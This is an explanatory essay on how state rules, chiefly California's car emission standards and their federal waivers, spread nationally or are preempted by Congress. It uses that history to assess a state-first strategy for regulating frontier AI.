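# When State Regulation Leads to National Technology Rules: Precedents for AI Safety

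## How state rules become national and how federal law overrides them

In the United States, the federal government and the states often regulate the same business activities, and a state sometimes acts on a new hazard years before Congress does. The state's rule may then spread until companies follow it nationwide. Congress may also pass a law that overrides the state rule and replaces it with a weaker one or none at all.

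The 118th Congress (2023–2024) considered dozens of AI bills but passed none that regulated the private market, while numerous states enacted AI laws of their own, according to law professor David Rubenstein's *Federalism & Algorithms* (2025). Many supporters of AI safety rules now seek them in state legislatures, hoping that state rules will become or bring about a national standard. Their main concern is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Most of the evidence on whether this state-first strategy works comes from American regulation of cars, climate, privacy, tobacco, spam and food labels, and interpreting it takes a little economics and some constitutional law.

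### Three routes from one state to the country

The lead state is the one whose rule came first or was strictest. Its rule can reach the rest of the country when companies choose to apply it everywhere, other states copy it, or Congress or a federal agency adopts it.

When companies follow one state's rule across the country although no federal law requires it, that rule becomes a de facto national standard. Rubenstein expects that the strictest state could set such a standard for AI. These standards form quickly but are also easily lost. Nobody outside the lead state can enforce the rule, and it loses all legal force if that state repeals it or Congress overrides it.

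When other states copy a rule, it gains legal force in more places, but whether they copy it tends to depend on politics. Rubenstein reports that more than 200 state lawmakers from over 45 states belong to a bipartisan working group on AI policy, but he also observes that preferences about regulation often divide by party rather than by state. States' versions of a rule can also differ. *New York, California, and Cleaning Supplies* (Brannon and Kemp, 2021) describes two large states competing to be the country's de facto regulator of the same goods. A company can satisfy both states with one product only if their rules are compatible.

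A state rule binds every company in every state only if the federal government adopts it. Federal adoption also gives Congress an occasion to decide what happens to existing state laws. Rubenstein warns that states that push too far may provoke Congress to intervene when more modest laws would not.

### When a company applies one state's rule everywhere

Suppose meeting the rule adds *c* dollars to each unit's cost. The company sells *S* units a year in the lead state and *N* elsewhere. Maintaining two versions costs *F* dollars a year in separate production runs, stock, testing and legal tracking.

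With two versions the company pays *c* × *S* + *F*. With one compliant version it pays *c* × (*S* + *N*). The in-state cost appears in both sums and cancels, so the company complies nationwide when

*F* > *c* × *N*

that is, when the cost of running two versions exceeds the extra cost per unit times the units sold outside the state.

A hypothetical manufacturer sells 1,000,000 heaters a year, 150,000 of them in the lead state, whose rule adds $8 to the cost of each heater. Maintaining a second version costs $5 million a year. Making the other 850,000 heaters comply would cost $6.8 million, so the manufacturer makes two versions and sells the compliant one only in the lead state. If several other states, which account for 250,000 heaters, copy the rule, only 600,000 heaters remain outside it. Making those comply costs $4.8 million, so the manufacturer switches to a single version, and its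 heaters meet the rule in every state even though only a minority of states adopted it.

The manufacturer can also leave the state. If each heater earned $60 before the rule, sales in the lead state brought in $9 million. The two-version plan costs $6.2 million ($1.2 million for the in-state heaters plus the $5 million), so the manufacturer stays. In a state that buys only 50,000 heaters, sales bring in $3 million but compliance costs at least $5.4 million, so the manufacturer leaves. This is one reason large states lead and small ones rarely do.

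A company that must publish a document pays to write it once, and letting people in other states read it costs almost nothing. With *c* near zero, the right-hand side is near zero, and practically any *F* is larger. California's AI law SB 53 imposes such a duty by requiring large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. The low cost of extending a publication duty nationwide is not evidence that the duty has an effect, however, since a company may be able to publish without changing its product. Duties that delay a release or disable a feature cost something for each customer elsewhere, and a software company can often switch a feature off by location, which keeps *F* low. A duty that governs how a developer trains a model is harder to confine to one state, because training a second model for everyone else would be very expensive.

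### Vogel's California effect

David Vogel, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, coined the term "California effect" for the spread of a large state's stricter rules. Such rules can spread through companies' choices as well as other states' laws. In an interview carried by WQLN (2022), Vogel pointed to California's efficiency rules for appliances, its labels for hazardous materials and its building codes. The prime example was car exhaust, for which Congress allowed California to set stricter limits than the federal ones.

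Vogel proposed that economic integration can pull standards up, which went further than disputing the popular expectation that competition for business drives them down. Nearly all scholars who had examined this "race to the bottom" disputed it, according to the introductory essay to *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, a volume that grew out of Vogel's book *Trading Up* (1995).

Evans (2018), reviewing Vogel's later history of Californian environmental policy in *Book Review*, points to two conditions that help the state's rules spread. One is a large market, for the reasons in the heater example. The other is administrative capacity. California created regulatory agencies, paid for research and gained a reputation for rules that others could adopt. Evans adds that adoption elsewhere helps politically, because Californians worry less about bearing the costs while everyone else enjoys the benefit.

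It remains unclear how general the effect is. In *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) used state-level data on the cost of pollution control from 1977 to 1994 to test whether other states moved with California. They found "at best a minor role for California". In *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?*, Perkins and Neumayer studied only cars, but across countries. They found evidence consistent with the upward pull where developing countries exported vehicles and parts to countries with stricter emission standards.

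The studies probably disagree largely because they measured different things. Overall spending on pollution control mostly reflects how factories operate, and a factory in Ohio can sell its products in California without following California's rules for factories. Exhaust limits apply to the car itself, wherever it was built. The effect should therefore be strongest for rules that a state can impose on a product at the point of sale.

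### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It follows from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law. Both Congress and federal agencies can preempt state law, but agencies must do so through binding regulations within the authority Congress has given them. State law remains in force where no federal law exists.

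Most of the examples below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer by the research staff of Congress.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Express preemption | A federal statute names the state laws that it displaces | The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars state laws relating to airline rates, routes or services |
| Conflict preemption | Nobody can obey both laws, or the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one | A federal ban on avocados with more than 7% oil would displace a state ban on those with less than 8% (a hypothetical from the Supreme Court) |
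| Field preemption | Federal law covers a subject so fully that states have no room even for matching rules | Arizona could not make it a state crime to break the federal rule on carrying alien registration papers |
| Federal floor | A national minimum that states may exceed | Federal hazardous-waste law lets states impose stricter requirements |
| Federal ceiling | A national rule that states may not exceed | Where a federal car safety standard exists, a state standard on the same aspect of performance must be identical |
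| Savings clause | A provision that preserves some state law | Meeting federal car safety standards does not exempt a manufacturer from liability under common law |
| Waiver | Federal permission for a state to keep its own rule where federal law would otherwise override it | California's permission to set its own exhaust limits for cars |

These categories are less clear-cut in court. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the plaintiffs sued Honda under state law because their car had no driver's airbag. Federal car safety law had both a ceiling and a savings clause, as the table shows. The Supreme Court relied partly on the savings clause to hold that the statute did not expressly preempt the suit. But it still ruled for Honda, because federal regulators had wanted manufacturers to choose among several kinds of restraint, and a state-law duty to install airbags would have defeated that aim.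 In 2011 the Court let a similar suit over seatbelts go ahead because the manufacturer's freedom to choose was not a significant federal objective in that case. A savings clause is therefore worth negotiating for, but it falls well short of guaranteeing that state-law claims will survive.

How much state law a federal statute overrides can also depend on single words. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts normally read a bar on state "requirements" to include duties that judges have developed through lawsuits, but the Supreme Court read a bar on "a law or regulation" about boat safety to cover only what legislatures and agencies enact. Where Congress has been vague, judges sometimes presume that it did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety, though they apply this presumption inconsistently. Rubenstein doubts that it would apply in any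 simple way to frontier AI, because states have long protected their residents but rules for the most powerful models affect national interests.

### Two constitutional limits

Congress can override state law by regulating private actors, but it may not simply order states not to legislate. A federal statute once barred states from authorizing sports betting, and New Jersey repealed part of its own ban anyway. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down the federal prohibition as a direct command to state legislatures. Earlier cases had concerned orders to act, and the federal government argued that an order not to act was different, but the Court called that distinction "empty". It held that a federal provision preempts state law only if it rests on a power the Constitution grants to Congress and is best read as regulating private actors.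 The betting provision did not meet the second requirement because it gave private actors neither a right to take bets nor a duty to avoid them.

How far *Murphy* restrains Congress depends on drafting. The airline statute also reads like an order to the states, but the Court accepts it because in substance it gives airlines a right to operate subject only to federal constraints. The Congressional Research Service (2018) notes that Congress may also make a state's power to regulate conditional on meeting federal standards.

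A 2025 proposal would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models or systems, without supplying federal rules in their place. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) argues that such a complete exclusion strained the limits of permissible preemption. This is plausible but far from certain, because a court might have read the provision, on the airline model, as giving AI companies a right to operate free of state rules. Congress could also word a future bill that way.

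States also face a limit under the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not improperly burden that commerce, even when Congress has passed no law. The doctrine is directly relevant to the California effect, because a rule that companies follow nationwide has most of its costs outside the state that wrote it.

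The Supreme Court took up such a rule in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California's Proposition 12 bans the sale in the state of whole pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small for them to turn around freely, or from those pigs' offspring. California imports almost all its pork, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. The producers conceded that the law treated Californian and outside farmers alike, but they asked for a near-automatic rule against state laws that in practice control commerce beyond the state's borders. The Court refused, observing that virtually all state laws affect other states. Farmers anywhere in the country must therefore meet California's housing rules to sell pork there (Tidgren, *California's Proposition 12 Survives Supreme Court Challenge*), unless Congress overrides them.

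The ruling protects state laws less than its result suggests. An older test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), lets courts strike down even a neutral law if its burden on commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Three of the five justices in the majority thought judges unfit to weigh pork prices against moral concern for animals. But according to the Federalist Society's summary, the four partial dissenters found that the producers had alleged a substantial burden and wanted the lower court to apply *Pike*. Justice Barrett agreed with them about the burden, and voted for California only because the law's costs and benefits were too different in kind for any court to compare. Opponents of a state AI law could therefore try to show a heavy burden on commerce and a local benefit that a court can measure.

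### The 60-vote threshold in the Senate

Most major bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to advance. State law stands until federal law overrides it, so 41 senators who oppose a preemption bill can usually preserve state laws by blocking a vote. However, a majority of senators could change the 60-vote rule. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Frustrations Spur New Attack on Chamber’s Signature Rule* (February 2026) described growing disdain for the rule in both parties, after another attempt to change how it works had failed.

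A budget reconciliation bill avoids the 60-vote threshold and can pass with 50 votes, but its provisions must directly affect the budget. The House had put the ten-year bar on state AI laws into such a bill. To meet the budget test in the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the provision so that states would receive certain federal funds only if they agreed not to regulate AI, the Texas Tribune (2025) reported. The Senate then removed it by 99 votes to 1, although it was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). The 60-vote rule had forced the sponsors into an awkward redraft, but the provision failed because it lacked even a simple majority.

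The Senate's 60-vote threshold obstructs strong federal standards as well as preemption. Unless one side holds 60 seats, a bill usually needs votes both from senators who want a uniform rule for business and from senators who want protection for the public. An obvious compromise is to preempt state laws in exchange for federal protections. Repealing the resulting law would take the same 60 votes, which helps both federal floors and weak federal ceilings survive changes of government.

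## Car exhaust standards, 1959 to 1990

In 1967 Congress barred states from limiting emissions from new cars and relied on federal limits instead, but it let California keep its own. Since 1977 other states have been free to copy California's limits, and federal regulators have adopted many of them.

### Los Angeles smog and the first exhaust limits

Wartime industry and a postwar population boom filled Los Angeles with smog. In 1947 California let its counties set up air pollution control districts. The Los Angeles district, the first in the country, banned backyard incinerators, limited smokestack emissions and paid for research. Arie Haagen-Smit of the California Institute of Technology then worked out how ozone, the main component of the smog, forms in the air, and identified cars as a key source. This history comes from *Regulation of Emissions from New Mobile Sources*, a chapter of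 the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), which Congress requested.

Local officials had little power over carmakers. When Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, wanted to require control devices on cars sold there, the county's lawyers advised that any such rule would be void until a satisfactory device was on the market.

A 1959 state law told California's director of public health to determine how much exhaust pollution was compatible with public health, but it did not require anyone to install anything. *Control of Automobile Emissions*, by Kennedy and Weekes, who were lawyers for Los Angeles County, describes the cautious scheme that followed. A new state board tested devices against the health director's standards, and installation became compulsory only once the board had certified two of them. The state's attorney general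 explained that requiring two was meant to keep prices down and encourage research, when some 44 devices were under development. Opponents replied that if the Salk polio vaccine had had to wait for a competitor, polio would have crippled many more children. The legislature eventually allowed a single device to suffice if it cost no more than $65, was cheap to maintain, lasted at least 50,000 miles and came from a company willing to license the patent to others.

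California first required a hose and valve to contain fuel vapor that leaks past the pistons into the crankcase. According to EBSCO's *Congress Passes the Motor Vehicle Air Pollution Control Act*, pressure from California, the largest single-state market for new cars, led manufacturers to promise exhaust-control devices by the 1967 model year. California's first exhaust limits took effect a year earlier, in 1966. They cut hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) from about 8.7 grams per mile in an uncontrolled car to 4.3, and carbon monoxide from about 90 to 44.

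### Why carmakers asked for federal rules

In 1965 Congress authorized the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare to set emission standards for new vehicles. James Quigley, an assistant secretary of the department, had told a Senate subcommittee that separate laws in Delaware, Maryland and Pennsylvania were the last thing a carmaker should want. "You would go out of your mind," he said, if you tried to design engines to meet all of them.

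The first federal limits, 4.1 grams of hydrocarbons and 34 of carbon monoxide, applied to 1968 cars and closely followed California's. *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, a 2026 opinion from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, quotes an appeals court's remark that these limits were "largely borrowed from California".

The 1965 law did not expressly preempt state standards, so other states could still write their own. According to *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), carmakers opposed California's limits at first, but once the limits were law, they argued that California was a special case and that neither Congress nor any other state needed to follow. They called for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own.

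The heater example explains the change. One strict state costs a manufacturer at most *F*, the yearly expense of maintaining a second version, but each further state with different rules could add roughly another *F*. Cars also take years to design, and a 1967 House committee report stressed that manufacturers had to make decisions far in advance and needed clear, consistent answers about emission rules.

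Most of this burden was still in the future. Ate Up With Motor's *Before the Muskie Act*, a detailed though admittedly incomplete timeline of early emissions law, describes other states' laws at the time as far less extensive or ambitious than California's. But witnesses at the 1967 hearings showed that several states were preparing to adopt standards, and the industry had long enough lead times that this was sufficient reason to go to Congress.

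### The 1967 fight over California's exception

Carmakers wanted a single national standard. The health department agreed that differing state rules would cause confusion and asked Congress to preempt them explicitly. Early discussions favored preemption in all 50 states, but California's members of Congress then argued for an exception.

One argument for separate California limits was that the state had unusually bad air. The Senate committee accepted this, finding that in 15 years of debate only California had demonstrated "compelling and extraordinary circumstances" that justified them. The committee also thought carmakers could keep costs down if they faced "only one potential variation".

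The other argument for the exception was that it would help the rest of the country. Senator George Murphy of California said that the state would "act as a testing agent for various types of controls" and that the whole country would benefit from the research. Representative John Moss, also of California, called the state's program "a unique laboratory". This argument gave members from other states a reason to vote for an exception that applied only to California.

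The Senate passed its version, which included the exception, by 88 votes to 0, according to *The Conservation Foundation Newsletter Analyzes Air Quality Act* (Muskie, 1967). The final law offers a waiver to any state that had adopted exhaust standards before March 30, 1966. Only California met that condition, though the law does not name it.

The other 49 states lost a power they had barely begun to use. *Motor Vehicle Air Pollution* (Currie, 1970) called the preemption provision "misguided" and urged Congress to abolish it, because it severely restricted states' power to deal with an urgent problem. Congress kept the provision but gave those states some choice in 1977.

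### How the statute stops at two standards

Three sections of the Clean Air Act now divide the power to set limits for new cars.

Section 209(a), an express preemption clause, bars states and local governments from adopting or enforcing "any standard relating to the control of emissions from new motor vehicles". States may still regulate how people use cars that are already registered. Courts have read the clause broadly. When the air quality agency for the Los Angeles area required fleet operators to choose low-polluting models, it argued that it was regulating buyers, not manufacturers. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that a rule about which new vehicles people may buy is also a standard.

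**Section 209(b)** creates the waiver. California must first determine that its standards are, taken together, at least as protective of public health and welfare as the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which took over the program after its creation in 1970, then invites comment and offers a public hearing. It must grant the waiver unless it finds one of the following:

1. California's determination was arbitrary and capricious.
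2. California does not need its own standards to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions.
3. The standards or their enforcement procedures are inconsistent with section 202(a), which governs the federal limits.

EPA has interpreted the third test as a question of feasibility. Either the technology must already exist or carmakers must have enough time to develop it, and the cost must not be excessive.

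The 1967 law required each Californian standard to be at least as strict as its federal equivalent, but reducing one pollutant can make another harder to control. A 1977 amendment allowed California's standards to be judged together instead. The House committee that drafted it wanted California to have "the broadest possible discretion" in protecting its residents. From 1981 to 1993, California allowed cars 7 grams of carbon monoxide per mile while the federal limit was 3.4, but for most of that time its limit on nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, was well below the federal one.

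A federal appeals court took the same view in *MEMA v. EPA* (1979). Makers of vehicles and parts had challenged a waiver for rules that limited how much maintenance a manufacturer could require of its customers, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Motor & Equip. Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA (I)* (1979). The limits mattered because a manufacturer had to pay for emission repairs only if the owner had followed its maintenance instructions. The court ruled against the manufacturers, holding that Congress had meant California to be "a kind of laboratory for innovation" and that anyone challenging the state's standards had to prove that those standards failed the tests.

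The tests still limit waivers. The same court set aside part of another waiver that year, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *American Motors Corporation v. Blum* (1979) records. Congress had given small carmakers two extra years to meet a strict limit on nitrogen oxides, and the court held that California had to give them the same extension.

**Section 177**, added in 1977, lets other states adopt California's standards without EPA's permission. Many states were failing to meet federal deadlines for cleaner air and wanted tighter limits on new cars. To use Section 177, a state must have an approved air quality plan, adopt standards identical to ones for which California has a waiver, and give carmakers at least two years' notice.

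Together the three sections limit the country to two sets of standards, federal and Californian. Section 209(a) bars states from writing their own limits, section 209(b) exempts only California, and section 177 lets other states adopt California's limits but not change them. Congress reasoned that this would not burden carmakers unduly, since they already had to build cars for California. In 1990 it also banned any state action that would in effect require a "third vehicle", different from both the Californian and the federal car.

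In terms of the heater example, a state that copies California reduces *N*, the number of cars the stricter rule doesn't cover, without adding another *F*. Section 177 therefore strengthens the California effect while protecting carmakers from the patchwork of state standards they had feared.

The cap is slightly looser in practice. EPA has let states adopt some of California's programs without others, and courts have let states use their own enforcement methods. When carmakers objected that electric cars designed for California would need changes for cold northeastern winters, EPA and the courts answered that making those changes was a marketing choice and did not create a third vehicle.

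### From California to the rest of the country

On-board diagnostics are the clearest example of a California requirement that became national. These systems use a car's computer and sensors to check its emission controls and alert the driver when a part fails. General Motors and Ford put early versions in some 1981 models to help with servicing and reliability. California regulators saw a use for them in pollution control, expanded what they had to monitor, and required them on new cars from the 1988 model year.

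Some manufacturers then chose to sell California's diagnostic system nationwide, although no federal rule required it. In 1990, two years after California's requirement took effect, Congress ordered diagnostics for new cars across the country. California and EPA phased in a more capable second generation from the 1994 model year, and nearly all new cars have had it since 1996. The system probably spread easily because cars already had the computer it needed, so the extra cost per car was low. Carmakers had also already shown they could build what Congress was requiring.

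Other controls followed a similar path, though with different delays. The National Academies compare the model years in which Californian and federal requirements took effect:

| Requirement | California | Federal |
|---|---|---|
| Crankcase controls | 1963 | 1968 |
| First exhaust limits | 1966 | 1968 |
| First limit on fuel evaporation | 1970 | 1971 |
| Limits that led to oxidation catalysts | 1975 | 1975, but less strict |
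| Nitrogen oxide limit that led to three-way catalysts on all Californian models | 1980 | 1981 |
| Second-generation diagnostics | 1994 | 1996 |
| Low-emission vehicles | 1994 | 1999 in New England, 2001 nationwide |

California's low-emission vehicle program, introduced in 1990, required the average hydrocarbon emissions of each manufacturer's new cars to fall over time. New York and Massachusetts used section 177 to adopt California's car standards in the early 1990s. The Los Angeles Times' *Clear Air in the House* described a 1989 agreement in Congress to make all cars nationwide meet California's new limits during the 1990s. It was the first clean-air agreement between Henry Waxman, who represented a Los Angeles district, and John Dingell of Michigan, who chaired the committee that controlled the bill. The federal limit on nitrogen oxides fell to 0.4 grams per mile in 1994, a level California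 had adopted in the 1980s. The federal hydrocarbon limit caught up more slowly and was close to California's by 2001.

Federal regulators did not copy all of California's policies. In 1990 California required carmakers to sell zero-emission vehicles, which at the time meant battery cars. Demand was weak, California relaxed the requirement, and EPA never adopted it. An earlier Californian attempt to move cars to methanol fuel also did not spread beyond the state. The National Research Council counts the original zero-emission mandate as a failure, but notes that a state experiment confines the risk of failure to a limited area. It also found that electric car research had helped hybrid cars.

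### The waiver record and the reach of California's rules

EPA has granted California more than 100 waivers and denied only one request in full, in 2008, for greenhouse gas limits. The process was less smooth than this record suggests. The National Academies found that EPA refused several requests "in whole or in part" in the early 1970s and granted others only on the condition that California narrow its program. California also changed some rules while EPA was reviewing them.

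Delay was a more persistent problem. California requested a waiver for its second-generation diagnostics in August 1990 and received it in October 1996, more than two years after the first affected cars had gone on sale. EPA approved the state's evaporation limits for 1996 to 1998 cars in August 1999, after all three model years had ended. Neither California nor the states that copy its standards can enforce them until EPA grants the waiver, so a slow federal review can weaken a state standard even if EPA never rejects it.

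By May 2025, 17 other states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's vehicle standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025). California's air regulator estimated that these jurisdictions and California accounted for 39.7% of new registrations of cars and other light vehicles and 25.4% of new heavy-vehicle registrations. Any single standard covers a smaller share, because many of the states adopted only some of the standards. The figures also predate Congress's repeal of three waivers in June 2025.

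### California's lead and Congress's 1970 targets

New cars in 2004 emitted 95% to 99% less pollution per mile than 1967 models, according to the National Research Council. California, whose rules often came first, shares the credit with Congress, which set the most demanding targets of the period.

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required cars' emissions of hydrocarbons, carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides to fall by 90% by the mid-1970s, although nobody yet knew how to achieve this. Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief sponsor, accepted that industries would have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". California's early law, by contrast, had imposed its requirement only after the board had certified two working devices. Carmakers lobbied hard against the 1970 bill and lost, according to *National Emissions Standards Act (1965)*, an encyclopedia entry on the car pollution laws.

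Catalytic converters were the main result of the standards. No 1974 car sold in the United States had one, but more than 80% of 1975 cars did. Federal and Californian limits both tightened that year, and California's were stricter. Since the converters appeared nationwide at once, California cannot have been their testing ground in the way Murphy described. Three-way catalysts, which also remove nitrogen oxides, did appear in California first, but only by a year.

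Congress did not hold carmakers to its original dates. In 1976 the House voted 224 to 169 for an amendment that would have postponed the full cuts in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide to 1982 and applied California's existing limits nationwide in 1980 and 1981, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 94th Congress > House > Vote 1169*. The bill did not become law. In 1977 the House voted 255 to 139 for another delay and a weaker target for nitrogen oxides, according to LCV's *Clean Air Act III* (1977), an environmental group's voting scorecard. While Congress debated when to enforce its limits, California had stricter ones in force, and the cars sold there showed what manufacturers could already build.

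The hydrocarbon limits give a rough estimate of how much California and Congress each contributed to stricter federal standards. Uncontrolled cars emitted 8.7 grams per mile. The 1968 federal limit, which regulators took from California, was 4.1 grams, a reduction of 4.6 grams. The 1980 limit was 0.41 grams, exactly a tenth of the 1970 level, as Congress had demanded, and a further reduction of 3.7 grams. The 2001 limit, which followed California's low-emission program, was an average of 0.075 grams by a slightly different measure, a further reduction of about 0.3 grams.

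Measuring the cuts in grams overstates the first step, which lowered the limit by about half, compared with 90% for the second and about 80% for the third. The first step was also the easiest, since engine adjustments and simple devices were enough to meet it. These figures are based on legal limits and do not show what cars would have emitted if either government had done nothing.

California reached 0.41 grams in 1977, three years before the rest of the country, but the number was almost certainly a target Congress had set in 1970. California and Congress influenced each other.

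California's lead therefore best explains the first national limits, the progress after 1990 and the timing of many rules in between. Congress was mostly responsible for the depth of the cuts in the 1970s and early 1980s, and only federal law could apply those cuts in states that had shown no interest in writing exhaust rules. The National Research Council found, however, that California usually followed EPA on heavy diesel trucks and off-road diesel engines.

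## Greenhouse gas standards for cars, 2002 to 2026

In 2002 California became the first state to order limits on greenhouse gases from cars. By 2012 its targets nearly matched the federal ones, and a carmaker that met the federal rule automatically satisfied the state's. That arrangement began to break down in 2018. By December 2026 EPA had repealed the federal limits, Congress had revoked three of California's waivers, and the administration was trying to remove several more.

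### California's 2002 law and the states that copied it

Assembly Bill 1493, written by the legislator Fran Pavley, ordered the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to achieve the "maximum feasible and cost-effective" reduction in greenhouse gases from new passenger vehicles, starting with 2009 models. The legislature ruled out the most unpopular methods, barring CARB from taxing fuel, banning sport utility vehicles, requiring lighter cars or lowering speed limits.

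CARB adopted its rules in 2004 and expected them to cut emissions from new vehicles by about 30% by 2016. Judge Beryl Howell notes in a 2026 *Memorandum Opinion* on California's waivers that the rules covered methane, nitrous oxide and air-conditioning coolants as well as carbon dioxide. A catalytic converter can remove pollutants that cause smog but not carbon dioxide, so a gasoline car has to burn less fuel to emit less of it. But a separate federal law had put the Department of Transportation in charge of fuel economy since 1975, and that law had its own preemption clause.

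More than a dozen states used section 177 of the Clean Air Act to copy California's limits. This burdened carmakers more than copying had in the past, because the greenhouse gas limits applied to the average of all the new cars a company sold in a state, and buyers in Vermont don't choose the same mix of pickups and small cars as buyers in California. A company could sell identical models everywhere and still exceed the limit in some states. In the heater example's terms, each state that copied the rule now added to *F*.

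Carmakers and dealers sued, arguing that the fuel economy law preempted the limits. In 2007 federal judges in Vermont and California ruled against them. The Vermont judge reasoned that once EPA grants a waiver, California's limit counts as a federal vehicle standard, which the Department of Transportation must consider when it sets mileage requirements.

### The Supreme Court and two opposite waiver decisions

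California asked for its waiver in December 2005. At the time, EPA maintained that the Clean Air Act gave it no power over greenhouse gases, a position that Massachusetts and other states were already challenging. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act. The Act therefore required EPA to limit emissions of these gases from new cars if it found that they endangered public health or welfare. The Court added that the Department of Transportation's authority over mileage did not excuse EPA from this duty.

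EPA still refused the waiver, announcing its decision in December 2007 and publishing its reasons in March 2008. It argued that Congress had created California's exception because of the state's unusual smog, whereas climate change affected the whole world, so California's conditions were not "compelling and extraordinary". On the day of the announcement, President George W. Bush signed a law raising the federal fuel economy standard to 35 miles per gallon by 2020. CARB responded that its own rules would bring California's vehicles to roughly 43 miles per gallon by then. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) cites that estimate as evidence that California was regulating fuel economy all along.

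The Obama administration reconsidered and granted the waiver in mid-2009, 16 months after the refusal, although neither the statute nor California's request had changed. According to Howell, EPA now held that opponents had to prove that California's conditions were not compelling, and that they had not done so. EPA cited the effect of warming on the state's ozone, along with snowmelt, wildfires and coastal damage.

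### The national program and its targets

In May 2009 President Obama announced an agreement between carmakers, California and the federal government. EPA and the Department of Transportation would jointly set standards for 2012 to 2016 models. Carmakers would drop their lawsuits, and California would accept compliance with the federal standards as compliance with its own.

The carmakers had little bargaining power. They had lost twice in court and expected EPA to grant the waiver, and General Motors and Chrysler were relying on federal rescue money. But they also gained a single national standard, which they had wanted since the 1960s. They would meet one national average instead of separate averages in more than a dozen states.

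The main federal target for 2016 was a fleet average of 250 grams of carbon dioxide per mile. In 2012 EPA set a target of 163 grams for 2025, after 13 carmakers had endorsed the plan. Burning a gallon of gasoline releases about 8,887 grams of carbon dioxide, so the equivalent mileage is

miles per gallon = 8,887 ÷ grams per mile

which gives 35.5 miles per gallon for 2016 and 54.5 for 2025. These are laboratory figures, and they assume that carmakers met the targets entirely by saving fuel. Credits for better air conditioners let them do somewhat less.

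California kept its own standards. Its next set of rules, Advanced Clean Cars, required a 34% cut in carbon dioxide from new cars between the 2016 and 2025 model years, and EPA approved them in 2013. The federal targets required a 35% cut over the same period. California then added a "deemed to comply" provision, which let manufacturers satisfy the state's greenhouse gas standards by meeting the federal ones nationwide. The state limits remained law but did not constrain manufacturers as long as the federal limits were about as strict. If the federal government weakened its limits, California could withdraw the option and enforce its own.

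The national program is strong evidence for the state-first strategy. California's requirement for 2016 came, in substance, to apply in every state, including those that had never considered adopting it. The fuel economy law alone would have required 35 miles per gallon in 2020, and the national program reached about that level four years sooner. In exchange, California accepted federal limits that were looser than its own in the first few years.

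How much California contributed to this is less certain. It probably had more influence on the strictness and timing of the first federal limits than on whether they were adopted. After *Massachusetts v. EPA*, a willing administration would probably have regulated greenhouse gases from cars anyway. But by 2009 California had worked out a feasible set of limits, and other states had given carmakers a reason to prefer a national rule.

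### The 2019 withdrawal and the carmakers' agreements

In August 2018 the Trump administration proposed to freeze the federal standards at their 2020 level and to withdraw California's permission to set its own. California used its safeguard in December, amending the "deemed to comply" provision so that only the federal standards as written in 2012 would count.

In September 2019 EPA withdrew the parts of the 2013 waiver that covered greenhouse gases and zero-emission vehicles. At the same time the Department of Transportation declared by rule that the fuel economy law preempted state carbon dioxide limits. California had kept its own standards in case EPA weakened the federal rule, but it needed EPA's permission to enforce them, and EPA was now weakening that rule.

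California turned to contracts with carmakers, and Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen announced terms in July 2019. Volvo joined them when the companies signed final agreements in 2020. They promised to cut average greenhouse gas emissions from their new cars nationwide by 3.7% a year through 2026. The 2012 federal standards had required cuts of nearly 5% a year, and the weakened standards that EPA completed in 2020 required about 1.5%. Over five years, the cuts add up to about 23% under the 2012 standards, 17% under the agreements and 7% under the 2020 standards. The agreements therefore kept more than half of the reductions that the weaker federal standards gave up, but only for the companies that signed. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler instead backed the administration in court.

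The agreements were still in place when EPA restored the waiver in March 2022, but they had been tested only briefly. The period without the waiver lasted two and a half years, and a friendlier administration took office partway through it. The companies also had business reasons to comply. Howell quotes an appeals court's finding that they had already invested in updating their fleets and saw "growing consumer demand for electric vehicles".

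In 2024 the appeals court used this evidence against fuel producers who had challenged the restored waiver. It held that they lacked standing because they had not shown that carmakers would change their plans if the court struck the waiver down. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2025, finding that the producers would probably recover some of their lost sales without California's rules. In effect, the courts disagreed about how far the California effect persists once the law behind it is gone. The Supreme Court's view is more plausible for requirements to sell electric cars, which companies have to meet whether or not enough customers want them.

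### The 2035 sales requirement

In 2022 CARB adopted Advanced Clean Cars II, which went much further than the national program. It required zero-emission vehicles, a category that included some plug-in hybrids, to make up 35% of each manufacturer's new car sales in the state for model year 2026 and 100% for model year 2035. About a dozen other states adopted at least part of the requirement. EPA approved the waiver in December 2024, a month before President Trump returned to office.

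This time major carmakers wanted relief from the state rule, with no stronger national standard in exchange. Toyota, General Motors and others lobbied for this relief, according to Shepardson (2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). The administration went through Congress, which was faster and much harder to undo than a waiver withdrawal like the one in 2019. A withdrawal would have required public notice and comment, and a later EPA could have reversed it.

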